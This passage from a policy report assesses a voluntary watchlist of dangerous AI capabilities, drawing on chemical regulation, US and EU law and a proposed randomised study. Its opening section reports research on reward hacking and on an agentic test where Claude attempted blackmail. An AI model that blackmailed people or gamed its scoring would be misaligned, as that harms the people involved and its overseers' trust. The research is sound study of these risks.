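| Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining* | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the training data | Bad choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent | No change on questions that the added text did not cover |
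| OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* | 340 million tokens | Small fall in good choices | No consistent effect in chat or when acting as an agent |

Hu and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked. They used invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. Documents that described Claude as never doing it lowered the rate of reward hacking to 3.5 per cent. The unfavourable documents did not increase reward hacking in one of the larger models, and the researchers could not explain why.

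Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first had ordinary training data, and the second had the same data with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two had the ordinary data plus invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions that offered a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. Removing the discussion of AI cut bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent, so text already on the internet seems to have some effect. Adding the documents about good behaviour to the ordinary data cut bad choices to 9 per cent.

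After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. This isn't entirely reassuring, because some increases in bad choices survived post-training when those documents came late in training. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is a crude measure of conduct.

OpenAI used a larger model and more realistic tests, which makes its result more relevant to commercial systems. It left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and still found that the effect mostly faded. On one test, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on unfavourable documents behaved better than the one trained on favourable ones.

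Kutasov and colleagues found a case where expectations from pre-training seemed to matter. Claude's safety training had mostly covered conversations, not situations where it could take actions, so in the blackmail test it appears to have relied on what it had read about AI. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The Euronews headline *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) leaves out the gap in safety training, which Kutasov and colleagues think was largely responsible.

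None of this obviously applies to a short list. A list of 3,000 tokens would need about 50,000 copies to match the amount of text Hu and colleagues used, and about 1.8 million to match the amount Tice and colleagues used. News coverage would add to the total, but hardly on that scale. An entry such as "finds software flaws" also doesn't describe an AI system choosing to do wrong. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any single text "a drop in the ocean". The group has an interest in that conclusion because it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, but the experiments support it.

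Alex Turner, who helped draw attention to the problem, reaches a similar view in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He wants developers to change how they train models and doesn't think people should stop discussing the risks.

Publishing test material needs more care than publishing the list itself. Anthropic found that about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its experiments got into the pre-training data of Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company from the experiment as though it were real. Anthropic thinks wider effects on the model's behaviour are very unlikely, but it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. It now adds a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so developers can exclude them from training data. A watchlist's publisher could do the same with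 its test examples, but this works only if people who copy the text keep the marker and developers filter for it.

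## Which conditions make voluntary action work, and does AI meet them?

Chemical companies were most likely to act when outsiders could measure the listed chemical, companies had to report it, and a law seemed likely. It also helped if large buyers insisted, a usable substitute existed, and producers were few enough to act together. As of early December 2026, AI doesn't fully meet any of these six conditions. Reporting duties are spreading, and federal regulation looks more likely since the November elections. But buyers rarely ask for restraint, there is no good substitute for a model that can hack, and developers who agree with each other to hold back risk an antitrust suit.

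### Where the conditions come from

| Condition | Main evidence from chemicals | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the item | All the emissions studies of 33/50 relied on factory figures, and a clothing brand can send a shirt to a laboratory | Case histories |
| Companies must report it | Kim and Lyon found that participants in a voluntary greenhouse gas register reported cuts while their emissions rose | Comparison with non-participants |
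| A law seems likely | ECHA found that Swedish use of chemicals moved to the Authorisation List fell by 41 per cent relative to similar chemicals | Controlled study |
| Buyers can insist | Some Danish companies barred chemicals on the government's advisory list from their products | Case histories and surveys |
| A usable substitute exists | Eaton planned to replace a solvent, while Eastman Kodak found no substitute for one and contained it instead | Case histories |
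| Few producers | All eight companies in the PFOA programme say they met its goals | Case history |

The prospect of a law is the only condition supported by a controlled study of companies' use of chemicals. The study's result has a wide margin of error, and the chemicals faced an actual permit requirement, which is stronger than the threat of a law. Maxwell and colleagues offer indirect support, having found that American firms cut toxic releases more where conservation groups were growing.

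The evidence that the number of producers matters is the weakest. The PFOA programme had only eight companies, but it also had measurable emissions, an agency that could regulate, and replacements under development, any of which could explain its success.

### What reviews of voluntary programmes add

*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research from rich and developing countries, concluded that voluntary programmes work best when the government checks members' claims and mandatory rules are a real threat, and that even then the effects are usually small. The 33/50 Program fits this pattern, because the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of its 17 chemicals. Chile's agreements with industry also did well. They had clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties, and fairly strong environmental regulation behind them. Mexico tried a voluntary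 programme for tanneries because it couldn't enforce mandatory rules, but the weaknesses that prevented enforcement also undermined the programme.

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's rules determined whether its members' environmental performance improved. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, as summarised in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008).

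Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* describes case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan that found effects of between zero and 28 per cent. The highest figure is for the 33/50 programme, though a later study that left out two ozone-depleting chemicals found that joining led to higher emissions. Energy and climate programmes achieved less than 10 per cent. Stronger incentives greatly increased participation but did little to increase each participant's cuts. In Denmark, for example, energy-intensive companies got back nearly all of a carbon tax if they signed an agreement, and had to repay the money if they broke it, but they cut their energy use or emissions by only 2 to 8 per cent.

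These results qualify the condition about law. Under pressure, nearly every developer may sign something without giving up much. German industry adopted stricter climate targets under government pressure, but cement makers' fuel efficiency improved no faster than it had over the previous two decades.

The case studies also offer some support for the condition about substitutes. A company can often treat or replace a toxic chemical, but reducing energy-related emissions mostly meant using less energy, which companies already had a financial reason to do.

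Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox": the programmes with the greatest benefits attract the fewest members because their entry requirements are strict. Performance Track, the EPA's flagship programme, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. There are far fewer AI companies to recruit, but stricter terms could still deter some of them from signing.

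### Measuring and reporting capabilities

Outsiders can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, and to test for one properly they need access to the model without the safeguards in the public version. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could make much better measurements, but either company can withdraw its promise, and buyers will learn little unless the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings.

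Reporting is becoming compulsory, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describe.

| Rule | Start | Main duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours (24 in some cases) and submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
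| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance |

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires registration, frameworks and risk summaries only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state review the frameworks.

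None of this creates a public register of capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and reportable incidents include loss of control or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. A model could therefore gain a listed capability without anyone having to file an incident report. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, was public and covered routine emissions.

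The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it easier for the Commission to check a developer's claims, but customers still can't look up which models have a listed capability.

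The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on outside audits but has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditor will assess whether controls work, so a company could pass the audit while keeping every capability on a watchlist.

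### Is a binding law likely?

Until November, developers had good reason to doubt that federal regulation was coming. The AI Responsibility Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration had also opposed state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable" and that the bill died in the state senate. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

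The midterm elections changed the outlook for legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump can still veto bills, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

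The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The original text would also have blocked new state duties on audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that one of the bill's two main sponsors released an outline on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. Her Republican co-author had not yet endorsed it.

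A separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, resembles a watchlist with legal force. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The bill would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed.

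Developers now have good reason to expect more reporting and auditing requirements. A ban on a particular capability is much less likely, so the prospect of new laws gives developers more reason to test for watchlisted capabilities than to remove them.

Pressure may also come from the courts. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The non-profits cite executives' warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. A respected public watchlist could serve as similar evidence in later cases.

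### Buyers and substitutes

Joel Tickner of the University of Massachusetts Lowell said in *REACH is the dominant driver for substitution* that, in chemicals, American companies face more pressure from retailers and brands, while European companies face more from regulation. In *Enhance Substitution and Support Better Chemicals Risk Management*, Reihlen, Fammler and colleagues suggest using public purchasing as well, for instance by requiring suppliers to replace carcinogens in their workplaces where they can.

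AI has no comparable buyer. The Pentagon did the opposite when it dropped Anthropic for refusing unrestricted military use. But the federal government does impose other conditions on AI suppliers. Bidders for its America.gov programme, which includes a chatbot, have to prepare for a zero data retention policy. A similar clause could require vendors to disclose their results for each capability on a watchlist. Large companies could ask for the same in their contracts.

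Many buyers may not want developers to show restraint. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make these products, arguing that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

Substitutes are more developed for biological weapons knowledge, which researchers have filtered out of small models with little loss of other skills. For hacking, the best available replacement is a narrow scanning tool that does only part of the work. Substitutes can also be hard to find. Reihlen and colleagues note that chemical suppliers rarely sell both a hazardous substance and its alternative, so a customer that wants to switch must look outside its usual supply chain. A company that buys its AI from one frontier developer could have the same difficulty.

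### Moving together without breaking competition law

There are few frontier developers, and several of their leaders have said publicly that they want to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Six days later, the subscribers filed their suit, calling the exchange an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

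The plaintiffs complain that competitors replaced "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case was still in its early stages in late October, when SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, according to Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026).

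Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. Under the White House accord, signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns too.

An independent watchlist would carry less legal risk if each developer decided separately how to respond, but it would also be less effective, because no developer could be sure the others would follow. A government could solve this problem by imposing the same rule on everyone or by explicitly allowing a narrow agreement.

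### Deadlines or voluntary action?

ChemSec, the campaign group behind the SIN List, doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. In *Alternatives Assessment and Substitution Planning Under REACH* (2024), ChemSec and the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, argue that strict rules with clear phase-out dates are the main incentive to replace hazardous chemicals. They say voluntary commitments are hard to monitor and "will only delay" the change. ChemSec can hold this view and still publish an advisory list, because much of the SIN List's value comes from the prospect that a law will follow.

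One proposal falls between a watchlist and a ban. Once a chemical was added to the Candidate List, every company using it would have to submit a substitution plan for each use, and the plan would be reviewed every year. Companies would also pay a fee based on the volume they used, rising over time. Submitting a plan would not entitle a company to keep using the chemical. An equivalent plan for AI is easy to imagine, but a fee would be difficult because a capability has no volume to measure.

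Reihlen and colleagues accept that bans end a use, but argue that legislation lags behind science and cannot minimise harm by itself. According to the Resources article, voluntary programmes make sense where a mandatory one lacks support or would take a long time, but not where people clearly want major changes.

The controlled evidence supports the campaigners on how much companies cut. Speed is the better argument for voluntary action, because chemical restrictions take years to prepare and a model can gain a new capability in months. But Coglianese and Nash raise the concern that a voluntary programme can relieve politicians of pressure to make tough decisions. It would be sensible to use a law with a deadline where the hazard is clear and testers agree on how to measure it, and a voluntary list where they are still working out how to do so. Help with biological weapons is close to being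 ready for law, while deception still belongs on a voluntary list.

### A specimen entry

The entry below shows what a usable watchlist might contain. The figures and dates are illustrative.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | Writes working exploits for previously unknown software flaws without human help |
| Hazard | A user could break into systems before their owners have a patch |
| What to test | The whole product, including its tools and any specialised models sold with it, with safeguards off |
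| Test | In an isolated network, give the product 50 programs, each with one serious flaw that its maintainers have confirmed but not published. Allow 24 hours for each program, and check every exploit. |
| Threshold | Working exploits for at least 5 of the 50 programs |
| Result | Reached, not reached or not tested |
| Safer alternative | A scanner that reports likely flaws and drafts repairs, and stays below the threshold in the same test |
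| Restricted access | Recorded separately and not counted as replacement |
| Not covered | Attacks that use known flaws, and attacks that trick people |
| Listed and due for review | 1 January 2027 and 30 June 2027 |

Testing the alternative the same way as the original product guards against regrettable substitution. The tester would keep the 50 programs secret and replace them for each round.

A fixed threshold also makes the chance of error easy to calculate. If the programs are independent, a model able to exploit 20 per cent of such flaws would fall below the threshold by chance in about 2 per cent of tests, and a model able to exploit 5 per cent would reach it in about 10 per cent. The publisher could reduce both errors by using more programs, at a higher cost.

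The alternative, a scanner that can't write exploits, is the weakest part of the entry because security teams sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The publisher should acknowledge this limitation, and the review should consider whether a better tool has appeared.

### How to measure whether a list works

A study of a watchlist's effect should begin before the list is published. Coglianese explains in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the EPA never collected emissions data on non-members of Performance Track, so it could not show that the programme had caused any improvement. There are too few frontier AI developers to divide into two groups, and all of them would see a public list, so the control group should consist of capabilities left off the list.

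The publisher could draft 40 entries and pair each with another of similar danger, commercial value and difficulty of removal. A coin toss would decide which entry in each pair to publish and which to hold back for 18 months. Independent testers would measure all 40 capabilities in every participating developer's products before publication and every six months afterward. The developers would not know which unpublished capabilities were in the study.

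Suppose that before publication, models complete 40 per cent of the test tasks for both the entries to be published and those to be held back. A year later, they complete 44 per cent of the tasks for the published entries and 52 per cent for those held back. The estimated effect of publication is a reduction of 8 percentage points, even though models improved in both groups. Researchers would test models with safeguards off to see whether developers had removed a capability, and with safeguards on to see whether they had restricted it. Researchers would also record and test any substitutes that developers offered.

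If the list had no effect, the published entry would do better than its partner in about half of the 20 pairs. The chance of it doing better in 15 or more would be only about 2 per cent, so that result would be fairly strong evidence that the list had worked.

The study would measure only what one more list added, because the best-known hazards are already on other lists. ECHA's Swedish study had a similar problem and could not measure the effect of the SIN List. If removing a published capability also weakened its unpublished partner, the effect would look smaller than it was, so paired capabilities should not depend on the same skills. If Congress passed a law covering some of the entries, researchers would have to analyse those pairs separately. The publisher should leave urgent new dangers out of the coin toss and report them privately to governments at once. The result would then apply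 only to hazards that can wait 18 months, which may not be the ones that matter most.
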